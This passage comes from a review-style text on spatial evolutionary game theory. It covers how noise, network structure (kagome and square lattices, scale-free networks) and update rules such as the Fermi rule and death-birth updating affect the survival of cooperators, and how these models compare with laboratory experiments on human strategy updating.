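The first newcomer may go back to defecting before step 3, because she earns only 1. That returns everyone to step 1, and the original triangle stays intact throughout. But if T is above 3/2, the player at the corner copies the defector who earns 2T, and the triangle breaks up.

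On the square lattice, the same defector earning 2T faced a cooperator earning only 2, so the defector was ahead whenever T was above 1. This differs from the triangle, where the newcomer is also a neighbour of the player at the corner and raises that player's payoff from 2 to 3. In the square block, the newcomer is not a neighbour of the cooperator whom the next defector faces.

Noise lowers the critical temptation on the kagome lattice because cooperators in a triangle sometimes switch to defection by mistake. But when the temptation T is between 1 and about 1.18, the share of cooperators is highest at a noise level well above 0, according to *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas*. Triangles protect cooperators at low noise, and at these low temptations moderate noise also helps them in the same kind of way as on the square lattice.

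| Network (four neighbours each) | Triangles | Critical temptation as K approaches 0 | K at which it is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | None | 1 | About 0.32 |
| Square lattice of four-player cliques | Only within each clique | 1 | Close to the square lattice |
| Random regular graph | Practically none | 1 | About 0.37 |
| Kagome lattice | Linked throughout | 3/2 | 0 |
| Random network of triangles | Linked throughout | 3/2 | 0 |

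The cliques in the second row are groups of four players who are all neighbours of one another, and each player has one further neighbour in another clique. Half of the possible pairs among a player's neighbours are linked, compared with a third on the kagome lattice. Yet the results are almost the same as on the square lattice, which has no triangles. Having many triangles is not enough because cooperation can spread from one triangle to the next only if they share players, and the cliques are joined only by single links.

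This led Szabó and colleagues to conjecture that, on networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours, cooperators can survive as the noise goes to zero if overlapping triangles span the whole network. Their evidence included a triangular lattice with six neighbours and a square lattice with diagonal links, where cooperators survived. Cooperators died out at low noise on the cubic and honeycomb lattices, which have no triangles.

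Szabó and colleagues knew of one exception, a line of players in which each plays the two nearest players on each side. Overlapping triangles run along the whole line, but the population becomes all cooperators or all defectors, with a sharp switch between the two as the temptation to defect, T, rises. Szabó and Fáth later reported that both strategies can survive on this line at low noise, but that the critical temptation still falls to 1 as the noise, K, goes to 0. Szabó and colleagues also warned that large cliques don't favour cooperation, because they resemble well-mixed populations.

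They may have missed a second exception. They list the body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours among the networks that support the conjecture. But no two of a player's eight nearest neighbours on that lattice are nearest neighbours of each other, so it has no triangles. If the simulation used only those eight links, something other than triangles can also let cooperators survive at low noise.

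Besides triangles, a network's longer loops also affect cooperation. When a group of cooperators grows in several directions, a defector between two branches can exploit both and block them. This happens often on the kagome lattice, where branches soon meet again. Vukov and colleagues found more cooperation on a network of randomly connected triangles, where long loops are rare, than on the kagome lattice. Of the networks they compared in which each player has four neighbours, this network supports the most cooperation at low noise. Above K ≈ 0.4, the ordinary random regular graph supports the most, since triangles no longer help much and that graph has few loops of any length.

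Noise helps groups of cooperators spread on that random graph. A newcomer at the edge of a group has only one cooperating neighbour, so she earns 1. The defectors beyond her earn T, which is more, so they will copy her only by mistake. Without mistakes, a group could recruit the immediate neighbours of its well-connected members but no one further away, and it would keep losing members at its tips.

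### How cooperators die out

Near the critical temptation, the remaining cooperators live in small, scattered colonies. Hauert and Szabó describe these colonies moving randomly across the lattice, occasionally splitting, merging or vanishing. An epidemic close to dying out behaves similarly, since infection spreads only by contact and an infected person can recover before passing it on.

Physicists call this kind of extinction directed percolation, after a model of liquid seeping through porous rock. On a two-dimensional lattice, the share of cooperators just below the critical temptation T* is proportional to

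(T* − T)^0.58.

On a lattice, the share of cooperators falls to about a quarter when T moves ten times closer to T*. On a random regular graph, where the share falls linearly, it would fall to a tenth. Cooperators on a lattice therefore remain fairly common until T almost reaches T*, then disappear abruptly. At T = 1.03, they survive within a range of noise, and their share follows the same law near both ends of that range.

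Simulations are harder to trust near the critical point, because random fluctuations become very large and the population takes longer and longer to settle. Szabó and Fáth mention runs of several weeks on a personal computer to measure a share of about 1 per cent accurately. A short run or a small lattice could easily give the wrong value for a threshold that lies only a few per cent above 1.

Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, tested the theory with much more computing power. They started with one cooperator on a triangular lattice of up to 16.8 million players and recorded how long her strategy lasted. At the critical point, its chance of surviving until time t should fall as t^−0.45, which means it drops to an eighth when t becomes 100 times as large. They measured an exponent of −0.44 in an ordinary two-player game and −0.45 in a game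 for groups of three. The critical points were far apart, however: with T = 1.1, cooperators needed an S above 0.038 in the two-player game and above 0.26 in their version of the three-player game.

They trace the agreement partly to a property of the Fermi rule. If two neighbours use different strategies, the probabilities that each copies the other add up to 1, so the payoffs affect only the direction of random change, not its amount. The thresholds also show that a network can work against cooperators, because in a well-mixed population cooperators would survive at any S above 0 in both games.

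### Why approximations fail at low noise

The equation for a well-mixed population assumes that a player's neighbours are a random sample of everyone. The simplest improvement is the pair approximation, which tracks how often two neighbours both cooperate, both defect or differ. It still assumes that the strategies of each player's other neighbours depend only on that player's own strategy. With this change, the theory correctly predicts that cooperators can survive on a network.

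The pair approximation's numbers are badly wrong, however. For the square lattice at K = 0.1, Hauert and Szabó's pair approximation predicts that cooperation survives at costs up to 0.290 of the net benefit, about 14 times the 0.0211 they found in simulations. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, it predicts that the critical temptation rises to 2 as the noise goes to zero, but the critical temptation falls to 1.

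The error probably comes from how the pair approximation treats new cooperators at the edge of a group. A player who has just copied her only cooperating neighbour earns 1, and a defector beyond her earns T. The approximation omits how she came to cooperate and gives her the same mix of neighbours as any other cooperator next to a defector. Many new cooperators in the calculation therefore have two cooperating neighbours and earn 2, which is enough to attract a defector with one cooperating neighbour if T is below 2.

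Following larger groups of players corrects this, but the calculation soon becomes very long. On the square lattice, blocks of four players are enough to give the correct limit of 1. With blocks of nine, the critical temptation at K = 0.4 is 1.0661, compared with 1.0728 in simulations. On the random regular graph, groups of five and eight still give the wrong limit, and Vukov and colleagues had to use groups of eleven. The kagome lattice is much easier because groups of three already capture the important triangle.

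Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, use a different refinement, sorting players by strategy and by how many of their neighbours cooperate, and writing an equation for each type. In their game, a player and her four neighbours form a group, and the group multiplies its contributions by r and shares them equally. Without noise, cooperators survive on a random regular graph if r is above 2.5. At very high noise, r has to be above 5, the value at which a contributor gets her whole contribution back. The equations agree with their simulations in both limits, but miss a sharp boundary found in the simulations at low noise.

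The result without noise is puzzling. When r is between 2.5 and 5, a cooperator earns more than a neighbouring defector exactly when she has more cooperating neighbours. The same is true in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma when T is between 1 and 3/2. At K = 0, only which player earns more matters, so the two games should develop identically on the same network. Yet Vukov and colleagues found that cooperators die out on this kind of network as the noise goes to zero.

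This may be because even very little noise has a different effect from none. In a closed ring of cooperators, each player has two cooperating neighbours, while each defector around the ring has only one, so without mistakes nobody in the ring ever switches. With even a little noise, someone eventually switches, and cooperation in the ring then breaks down. If so, cooperation at exactly K = 0 is weak evidence about players who make rare mistakes.

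### Noise that comes from outside

Cooperation on the square lattice at T = 1.03 first appears and then disappears as K increases. Szabó and Fáth compare this to coherence resonance, in which the response is strongest when random disturbances are of intermediate strength. The better-known stochastic resonance also involves a regular outside rhythm, such as the seasons. The comparison describes the shape of the curve, but the causes are the effects of noise described above, such as blurring defectors' slight leads and letting groups of cooperators extend.

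Perc's 2006 model showed that fluctuating payoffs can have a similar effect to mistakes in copying. The fluctuations don't have to be random; in *Chaos promotes cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2006), they come from deterministic but chaotic equations. When the fluctuations are a suitable size, cooperators do well over a wide range of payoffs at which everyone would otherwise defect.

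Environmental noise seems to matter when conditions keep changing. *Effects of spatial environmental noise on evolution of cooperation* (Kim and Son, 2026) models a line of sites, some of them empty, where the quality of the environment affects the players' chances of dying. When the quality of each site changes at random from moment to moment, stronger noise widens both the range of conditions in which cooperators do well and the range in which the whole population dies out. When each site has a random quality that never changes, the boundary between cooperators and defectors hardly moves. The players' errors play no part in this result, so it is evidence about unpredictable surroundings rather than bounded rationality.

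Other features of a model can greatly shift the level of noise that favours cooperation. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025) studies players who have reputations and whose game can change. It compares noise levels of K = 3, 5 and 10 and finds more cooperation at higher noise, especially on a square lattice. In the plain weak Prisoner's Dilemma on that lattice, K = 3 would be too noisy for cooperators to survive even at T = 1.03.

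### Would players evolve the right amount of noise?

In all these models, the modeller sets one K for all players. *Selection of noise level in strategy adoption for spatial social dilemmas* lets K evolve instead. Each player has her own K, and when she looks at a neighbour, she decides separately whether to copy the neighbour's strategy and whether to copy the neighbour's K. She makes both decisions using the Fermi rule with her current K.

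On a square lattice with T = 1.05, players started with five different values of K, and only one value remained after about 1,000 time units. It belonged to neither the most accurate nor the most careless players, and it was always slightly below the value that produces the most cooperation when everyone has the same K.

A player's K doesn't directly affect what she earns. A suitable K presumably spreads because cooperators last longer in neighbourhoods where it is common, and players with cooperating neighbours earn more and attract more imitators. The other results fit this account. If all the starting values of K are too low or too high for cooperators to survive, cooperation soon dies out and everyone earns nothing. Players then copy one another's K at random, so chance determines which value takes over. If players occasionally switch strategy at random, cooperators never vanish completely,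 and selection for a particular K resumes. At T = 1.1, slightly above the range in which cooperators can survive without such switches, selection favours a K of about 0.25.

On the kagome lattice, the noise level K that evolves depends on the population's starting values. At T = 1.1, players whose K starts below 0.038 evolve towards zero noise, and players who start above it evolve towards K = 0.212. If the starting values cover the whole range, the population evolves towards 0.212. When T is above about 1.185, only the lowest values survive, because cooperators then depend on the triangles and mistakes break these up.

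The model assumes that players can recognise how strongly a neighbour responds to payoffs, which is much harder to see than whether she cooperates. It also keeps the payoffs fixed. In preliminary simulations where players could also copy a neighbour's temptation value, T, the population quickly settled on a low T and only afterwards on a common level of noise.

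## How much do the conclusions depend on the rule chosen?

The update rule can matter as much as the game, the network or the level of noise. Suppose each player in the donation game has four neighbours, and a cooperator loses c for each neighbour she gives b. When selection is weak, one common rule favours cooperation if b is more than four times c, while another never favours it, however large b is.

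### Who competes with whom

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) compares several update rules by a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population. Selection favours cooperation if this chance is greater than 1/N, the chance for a neutral strategy in a population of N.

Under death-birth updating, a random player dies and her neighbours compete for the empty site, with chances proportional to fitness. Under birth-death updating, a player reproduces with probability proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a random neighbour. Under imitation updating, a random player keeps her strategy or copies one of her neighbours, in proportion to fitness. *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (Ohtsuki and Nowak, 2006) adds the Fermi rule, which it calls pairwise comparison, and finds that it gives the same results as birth-death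 updating when selection is weak.

The results differ because the rules make different players compete.

1. Under weak selection, strategies spread almost at random, so neighbours tend to share a strategy. Leave out one neighbour of each player. Among the other z − 1, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator than a defector has.
2. Under death-birth updating, the competitors are two neighbours of the empty site. The player who died affected both equally. From her other neighbours, the cooperator receives b more than the defector, but she pays zc. She is ahead if b − zc is positive, which means b/c > z.
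3. Under birth-death updating and the Fermi rule, the competitors are each other's neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among her other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator herself as a neighbour. Both receive the same benefits, so the cooperator is behind by zc, whatever b is.
4. Imitation updating involves both kinds of contest. The reviser's strategy competes with her neighbours' strategies, as in step 3, and the neighbours' strategies compete with one another, as in step 2. A condition from Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, gives these contests weights in the ratio 2 to z. Selection therefore favours cooperation if −2zc + z(b − zc) is positive, or b/c > z + 2.

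| Rule | Whose strategies compete | Selection favours cooperation if | With z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | All neighbours of an empty site | b/c > z | b/c > 4 |
| Imitation updating | The reviser and all her neighbours | b/c > z + 2 | b/c > 6 |
| Birth-death | Two neighbours | Never | Never |
| Fermi rule | Two neighbours | Never | Never |

Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the death-birth condition in simulated populations of 100 and 500, with a million runs for each estimate. Cooperators needed b/c slightly above z, and the excess was smaller in the larger population. For birth-death updating, *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) shows that weak selection never favours cooperation, whatever the starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors.

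This is consistent with cooperators surviving on the square lattice under the Fermi rule, because they do so at moderate noise and low temptation, while weak selection means very high noise.

### Looking at more neighbours

A player who follows the Fermi rule looks at one neighbour, while one who follows imitation updating looks at all of them. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* treats these as two ends of a spectrum. Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, gives a criterion that covers the cases in between. Suppose each player looks at s random neighbours and gives her own payoff the same weight as each of theirs. On a large network where everyone has z neighbours, the criterion becomes

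b/c > z + 2(z − 1)/(s − 1).

With four neighbours, b/c must exceed 6 if players look at all four, 7 if they look at three and 10 if they look at two. If they look at only one, no benefit is large enough. Noise is equally high in all these cases, so the difference comes from how much players know about their neighbours.

Reluctance to change strategy has a similar effect to looking at fewer neighbours. Wang and Szolnoki modify imitation updating by multiplying the reviser's own fitness by a factor m. For the donation game, their condition becomes b/c > z + 2m, where z is the number of neighbours. Setting m = 0 gives death-birth updating, and m = 1 gives imitation updating. With m = 10 and four neighbours, b/c must exceed 24. As m grows without limit, the condition approaches the one for birth-death updating.

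Their own model is a public goods game on a square lattice, where each player belongs to five groups of five. In a large population, cooperation is favoured only if contributions are multiplied by more than 3.6 when m = 0, 3.9 when m = 1 and 5 when m is very large. At 5, a contributor gets her whole contribution back, so there is no longer a dilemma. Wang and Szolnoki attribute the higher thresholds to slower growth of clusters. They also cite studies in which a suitable amount of reluctance helps cooperation under strong selection, where players respond strongly to payoffs, so their result may not hold there.

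### Snowdrift and Stag Hunt on the same network

Ohtsuki and Nowak extended the analysis to other games. Under weak selection, they found, a network has the same effect as a change in payoffs in a well-mixed population. S rises by an amount Δ, T falls by Δ, and the replicator equation then applies as usual. The size of Δ depends on the rule:

- Fermi rule and birth-death: Δ = (R + S − T − P)/(z − 2)
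- Imitation updating: Δ = [(z + 3)(R − P) + 3(S − T)]/[(z + 3)(z − 2)]
- Death-birth: Δ = [(z + 1)(R − P) + S − T]/[(z + 1)(z − 2)]

(*Evolutionary game theory* prints the last two under each other's names. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* has the death-birth formula as it is here.)

Under the Fermi rule, Δ is positive only if R + S is larger than T + P, meaning that cooperation earns more than defection against a partner who picks at random. In the donation game, R + S − T − P is −2c, so the network never helps. The other two rules give more weight to R − P, the gain from mutual cooperation.

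The Snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 2, and the Stag Hunt with payoffs 5, 0, 3 and 4, show how much the update rule can matter when each player has four neighbours.

| Population and rule | Snowdrift: final share of cooperators | Stag Hunt: share of stag hunters above which stag spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 50% | 67% |
| Network, Fermi rule or birth-death | 50% | 83% |
| Network, imitation updating | 79% | 69% |
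| Network, death-birth | 90% | 63% |

In Snowdrift, death-birth and imitation updating always lead to more cooperation on a network than in a well-mixed population. The Fermi rule does so only if b is more than 1.5 times c, and it leads to less cooperation if b is below that. In the example, b is exactly 1.5 times c, so the network makes no difference under the Fermi rule.

The rule can also change which equilibrium a population is more likely to reach. In a well-mixed population that starts evenly divided, stag hunting spreads only if the reward for a joint catch is above 7, the point at which it becomes risk-dominant. On the network, the threshold is also 7 under the Fermi rule, but it is 6.1 under imitation updating and 5.8 under death-birth updating.

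### Lattices under strong selection

Most simulations of cooperation on lattices use much stronger selection. In *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008), Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez disputed the common view that lattices have much the same effect whatever the update rule. They fixed R = 1 and P = 0, varied S and T, and compared several rules on lattices and random networks.

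Their benchmark was proportional imitation in a well-mixed population, which follows the replicator equation. Compared with this benchmark, a model that uses proportional imitation on a lattice changes only who meets whom. If the modeller also changes the update rule, they can easily mistake an effect of the rule for an effect of the network.

The table summarises the results in *Evolutionary game theory* for lattices with eight neighbours, compared with that benchmark.

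| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Almost no effect | Less cooperation in most games | More cooperation |
| Payoff-weighted copying | Almost no effect | Less cooperation in most games | More cooperation |
| Imitate-the-best | Much more cooperation in many games | More cooperation in many games | More cooperation |
| Best response | No effect | Small changes in both directions | Starting share matters less |
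| Fermi rule, low noise | Similar to proportional imitation | Similar to proportional imitation | Similar to proportional imitation |
| Fermi rule, high noise | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect |

Nowak and May found that cooperators can flourish on a lattice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but this result depends heavily on their imitate-the-best rule. With proportional imitation, the lattice helps cooperators only in a small range of Prisoner's Dilemmas.

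Under most imitation rules, lattices increase cooperation in the Stag Hunt and reduce it in Snowdrift. Triangles of neighbours preserve local groups in which cooperation is more common than average. These groups grow in the Stag Hunt, because cooperation is the better choice when enough neighbours cooperate. In Snowdrift, defection is the better choice in such a group, so some members switch to it.

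In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that a lattice often reduces cooperation in Snowdrift. This surprised researchers because cooperation is easier to sustain in that game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hauert and Doebeli argued that the payoffs in Snowdrift prevent cooperators from forming compact clusters. But in 1996, Timothy Killingback and Doebeli had found that a lattice increased cooperation in the equivalent Hawk–Dove game.

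*Evolutionary game theory* traces the disagreement to the update rule, which was imitate-the-best in the 1996 study and proportional imitation in the 2004 study. In the review's own simulations of both rules on the same lattice with eight neighbours, the lattice helped cooperation in Snowdrift if b was more than about 1.2 times c under imitate-the-best, but only if b was more than about 3.8 times c under proportional imitation. With b = 3 and c = 2, the lattice therefore increases cooperation under imitate-the-best and reduces it under proportional imitation.

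This explanation is more convincing than Hauert and Doebeli's. If the payoffs alone were responsible, clusters would have to behave very differently on either side of the boundary between Snowdrift and the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the two games are almost identical there. When both games use the same rule, the results change smoothly across the boundary.

The rule also determines whether the results depend on players revising simultaneously. Under proportional imitation, simultaneous and one-at-a-time revision give practically the same results. Under imitate-the-best, they differ mainly in Snowdrift games with high T and low S. Huberman and Glance's example, in which cooperation collapsed when players revised one at a time, lies in this region.

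### When players consider their own options

Under best response, the network has much less effect on the outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player does better by defecting than by cooperating, however many of her neighbours cooperate, so all players defect on every network.

In Snowdrift, the network has a small effect because players have a whole number of neighbours. If b = 3 and c = 1.8, a player with eight neighbours does best to cooperate when at most four of them do. That threshold is the same if c is 1.7 or 1.9, so cooperation changes in steps as the payoffs change. Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues found in 2005 that these steps lie above the well-mixed result for some payoffs and below it for others.

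The logit rule adds errors to this calculation. In the donation game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by the same amount whatever her neighbours do, so the arrangement of the links doesn't affect her choice. If players average their payoffs over their neighbours, the share of cooperators is exactly the same as in a well-mixed population.

In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, a logit player earns T − 1 less by cooperating than by defecting for each neighbour who cooperates. When noise is very low, she almost always defects if she has a cooperating neighbour. If she has none, both strategies earn the same and she chooses either with equal probability. Cooperators then survive on a lattice mostly as isolated players surrounded by defectors, whereas under the Fermi rule they survive in clusters.

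### Hubs and average payoffs

On the networks considered so far, every player has the same number of neighbours. In a scale-free network, most players have few neighbours and a small number, called hubs, have very many. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperators do much better on such networks.

A hub earns a lot because she plays many games, so her neighbours tend to copy her. If she defects, they start defecting too, and she loses the benefits of their cooperation. If she cooperates, they start cooperating and her payoff rises further. Cooperating hubs therefore last longer than defecting ones.

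*Evolutionary game theory* finds that this advantage is large and robust in Snowdrift but much smaller in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The advantage also depends on the update rule. Under imitate-the-best, cooperation in the Stag Hunt falls as players' numbers of neighbours become more unequal, while cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is highest on random networks, where these numbers differ only moderately.

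The mechanism also requires players to compare total payoffs. If they compare average payoffs instead, a hub loses the advantage of playing more games. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperating hub can earn at most 1 per game on average, the same as a cooperator with two neighbours. The hub can still influence many neighbours, but they have no special reason to copy it.

Even with total payoffs, the hub's lead depends on the zero point of the payoff scale. For example, a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours might earn 10, and a defector with four neighbours might earn 3.6. If each link reduced a player's payoff by 0.6, regardless of strategy, the hub's payoff would fall to −2 and the defector's to 1.2, so the hub would copy the defector. On a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, this deduction would have no effect under the Fermi rule.

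Weak selection also reduces the benefit of hubs. In Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations of death-birth updating on scale-free networks, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c had to exceed roughly the average number of neighbours for cooperation to be favoured, though this rule fit slightly less well than on other networks. The finding of high cooperation on scale-free networks therefore applies to players who respond strongly to total payoffs.

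Frequent random switching between strategies can remove the benefit even when selection is strong. Mittal, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior*, used the Fermi rule but also let players switch strategy at random. When random switches were rare, selection could favour cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks with unequal numbers of neighbours. When random switches made up 90 per cent of revisions, selection favoured cooperation only in games without a dilemma.

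For weak selection with frequent switching, they derive the condition

(R − P)/(T − S) > (κ + 1)/(κ − 1),

where κ is the mean of two numbers: how many neighbours players have on average, and how many their neighbours have on average. Hubs raise κ, which makes the condition slightly easier to meet. But the right side is always above 1, while in every Prisoner's Dilemma the left side is below 1, because T is larger than R and P is larger than S. No network can therefore satisfy the condition in that game.

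### When players follow different rules

In the models above, every player uses the same rule. Wang lets players differ in how many neighbours they look at and how much weight they give their own payoff. Wang's model averages payoffs and assumes weak selection, and researchers generally expect hubs to make cooperation harder under these conditions.

On a scale-free network, cooperation becomes easier if hubs look at more neighbours than other players. It also becomes easier if hubs give their own payoff more weight, provided players on average give theirs substantial weight. The opposite assignments make cooperation harder and can even favour spite, which means lowering one's own payoff to harm others. When players on average give their own payoff little weight, cooperation is slightly easier if hubs give theirs less. On a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, who gives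 their own payoff more weight makes no difference, and cooperation is easiest when everyone looks at the same number of neighbours.

The benefit of attentive hubs fits the earlier result about information. Looking at more neighbours creates more contests between players who are two steps apart, the contests that cooperators can win. The benefit of self-reliant hubs is harder to explain, because cooperation is harder when all players are reluctant to copy. A cooperating hub who keeps her strategy longer may give her neighbours more time to copy her.

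Wang reports that data from collaboration networks on GitHub, a website for sharing software code, support the predictions about hubs. Such effects depend on who follows which rule as well as on how common each rule is, so models that give everyone the same rule can't capture them.

### A limit on comparing oneself with others

*The Cooperation Ceiling* proves that average cooperation in a well-mixed population is at most one half when players only compare themselves with one another. The theorem covers two-strategy games with any finite number of players, who may have different payoffs, and makes four main assumptions.

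1. A player's chance of switching depends only on what players are earning now. It never falls when someone who uses the other strategy earns more, and never rises when she herself or someone who shares her strategy earns more.
2. The rule and exploration treat both strategies alike.
3. If everyone earned the same, starting with additional cooperators would never lead to fewer cooperators after the next step.
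4. Whenever both strategies are present, every defector earns more than every cooperator.

The Fermi rule and the Moran process meet the first three assumptions if exploration is equally likely to produce either strategy.

The proof compares the population with an imaginary one in which everyone earns the same. Swapping the names of the strategies changes nothing there, so the average share of cooperators is one half. The actual payoffs make switches to cooperation less likely and switches to defection more likely. The proof then matches the random events in the two populations so that every cooperator in the actual population is also a cooperator in the imaginary one. The actual population therefore never has more cooperators than the imaginary one, so its average share is at most one half.

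The paper applies the theorem to a public goods game in which contributions are multiplied by r and shared equally among N players. Everyone receives the same share, so r has no effect on cooperation under the Fermi rule. When players consider their own options instead, cooperation exceeds one half exactly when r is greater than N, which is when a player's share of the return on their own contribution is larger than the contribution.

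In a population that otherwise follows the Moran process, enough players who consider their own options can raise cooperation above one half when r is larger than N. These players reduce cooperation when r is smaller than N.

The theorem does not rule out cooperation on lattices, because its fourth assumption fails there. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector surrounded by defectors earns nothing, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns z. Rules based on comparison can favour cooperators on a network because some cooperators earn more than some defectors.

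### Can a modeller choose a rule to get a result?

With so many rules available, a modeller who wants cooperation to evolve can often find one that produces it. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find it especially troubling that the order of births and deaths can decide the outcome. Natural populations don't alternate strictly between one birth and one death, and they write that whether population structure promotes cooperation "should not hinge on a simplifying assumption".

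They propose a mixture of the two processes, which makes the contrast less abrupt. If a fraction δ of the steps are death-birth and the rest are birth-death, combining the two contests in the donation game gives the condition b/c > z/δ. With four neighbours, b/c must exceed 4 if all steps are death-birth, 8 if half are and 40 if a tenth are. Cooperation becomes steadily harder as death-birth steps become rarer and is impossible only when there are none, but the modeller still has to know δ to apply the condition.

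One reply to the objection is that different rules describe different settings. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games*, for example, classifies death-birth and birth-death updating as genetic processes, and imitation updating and pairwise comparison as cultural ones. This is a good reason to keep several rules, but knowing whether a process is genetic or cultural isn't enough to choose between them. In each class, one rule can favour cooperation under weak selection and the other can't.

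Choosing a rule requires more specific evidence. For organisms, a modeller needs to know whether neighbours compete for sites left empty by deaths or offspring displace established neighbours. For people, the modeller needs to know how many others they look at, whether they compare total or average payoffs, and whether they consider what they themselves would gain by switching strategies. Researchers can investigate these questions without first knowing which answers would produce cooperation.

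*Evolutionary game theory* concludes that almost every detail of such models affects the outcome, and warns against generalising from one rule to another. Its most consistent result for lattices is more cooperation in the Stag Hunt under the imitation rules it compares, but even this effect becomes much weaker when noise is high or players use best response. Without evidence for a particular rule, a modeller can at least check whether a result holds under two rules that differ in which players compete, such as imitation updating and the Fermi rule.

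## Do people update their strategies in this way?

When people play the Prisoner's Dilemma on a lattice, they change strategy far more often than most models assume, even when they have no neighbour to copy. They are also more likely to switch when a neighbour who made the other choice earned more, as the Fermi rule predicts. But researchers disagree about whether people are responding to their neighbours' earnings.

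### How much noise people show

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had 400 biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn play for money in groups of 16. A computer placed each group on a four-by-four lattice with opposite edges joined, so everyone had four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid each player 30 cents and mutual defection paid each 10. When one player defected against a cooperator, the defector got 40 cents and the cooperator got nothing. This is in effect a donation game in which a cooperator gives up 10 cents to give a neighbour 30.

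The students played 25 rounds and made one choice per round that applied to all four neighbours. After each round they saw what each neighbour had chosen and earned. In 15 of the groups everyone kept the same neighbours, and in the other ten the computer moved the players to new positions every round.

In the groups with fixed neighbours, imitate-the-best predicted 62 per cent of choices at first. In the other 38 per cent, players chose something other than what the highest earner in their neighbourhood had done. This share shrank by about 4 per cent of its value each round.

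Some players had four neighbours who had all made the same choice as them, so they had no other choice to copy. Defectors in this position switched to cooperation in 25 per cent of 1,400 cases, and cooperators switched to defection in 28 per cent of 45 cases. Someone who picks one of two strategies at random will pick her current one half of the time, so these figures correspond to an exploration rate of about 50 per cent. The exploration rates in *The Cooperation Ceiling* run from 0.1 to 10 per cent.

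To estimate the intensity of selection, Traulsen and colleagues compared each player with the highest earner among the neighbours who had made the other choice. The Fermi rule uses a random neighbour, but the researchers could not tell which neighbour a student had in mind. The best-fitting Fermi curve had β = 1.20 ± 0.25 per euro, or K ≈ 0.83 euros. According to this curve, the probability of copying a neighbour is 0.62 if the neighbour earned 40 cents more than the player, and 0.77 if the neighbour earned a euro more.

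Fitting a single curve to both strategies hides the fact that cooperators are more likely to switch than defectors when payoffs are equal. With separate curves, a cooperator whose best-paid defecting neighbour earned the same as she did switches with probability 0.53, compared with 0.31 for a defector in the equivalent position. Modellers who use these estimates in the paper's summary equations would count spontaneous switching twice, because the equations add it to curves that already include it.

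This is a lot of noise for a lattice. Mutual cooperation pays 20 cents more than mutual defection, and K is 4.2 times that amount. In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, where the same difference is 1, cooperators benefit most from the square lattice when K is about 0.32. The benefit of cooperation was also only three times its cost, whereas under the Fermi rule with K = 0.1 it has to be more than 48 times the cost to sustain cooperation. The expectation that this lattice would sustain cooperation therefore came from the imitate-the-best rule, since the Fermi rule gave no reason for it.

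Despite the noise, selection is not weak, because multiplying β by a payoff gap of 40 cents and by the population size of 16 gives nearly 8.

### Fixed neighbours made no difference

Cooperation started at about 70 per cent and declined in the same way whether neighbours were fixed or changing. Traulsen and colleagues reproduced this decline with a simple model in which players choose at random with a probability that falls from 0.76 at the first revision to about 0.31 at the last, and otherwise imitate their best-performing neighbour. This much random choice breaks up any group of cooperators before it can grow.

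In *The Future of Social Experimenting*, a commentary on the experiment, Helbing and Yu (2010) pointed out that this conclusion applies to the time spans that experiments can reach. If random choice kept declining at the same rate, it would fall to 5 per cent after about 70 revisions, which might be low enough for clusters to form. But in a longer experiment in Madrid, described below, cooperation still declined when people returned to a fixed lattice after more than 100 rounds.

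In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the German data to compare the two kinds of group in more detail. Median earnings were 15.40 euros with fixed neighbours and 15.00 euros with changing ones. Universal defection would have paid 10 euros and universal cooperation 30. Nobody cooperated in every round, and only 11 of the 400 players always defected. Players also revised their choices in much the same way in both kinds of group.

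They then simulated three rules with parameters from the data: imitate-the-best with exploration, the Fermi rule with exploration, and a rule called moody conditional cooperation, which ignores payoffs. The lattice gave cooperators no advantage under any of them, even when it was much larger than the one in the experiment. The lattice did help cooperators under imitate-the-best without exploration, but people don't behave that way.

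Imitate-the-best with exploration matches the average level of cooperation well, but this is weak evidence for the rule. The highest earner is nearly always a defector, so cooperation in the simulation comes almost entirely from random choice. The modellers had fitted the amount of random choice to the data. Traulsen and Glynatsi (2023), in *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory*, advise against comparing average cooperation between an experiment and a simulation without also comparing how players change their strategies. They add that fixation probabilities are of limited use for understanding behavioural experiments, and question whether models with very rare exploration make meaningful predictions for such experiments.

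### Why defectors look like imitators

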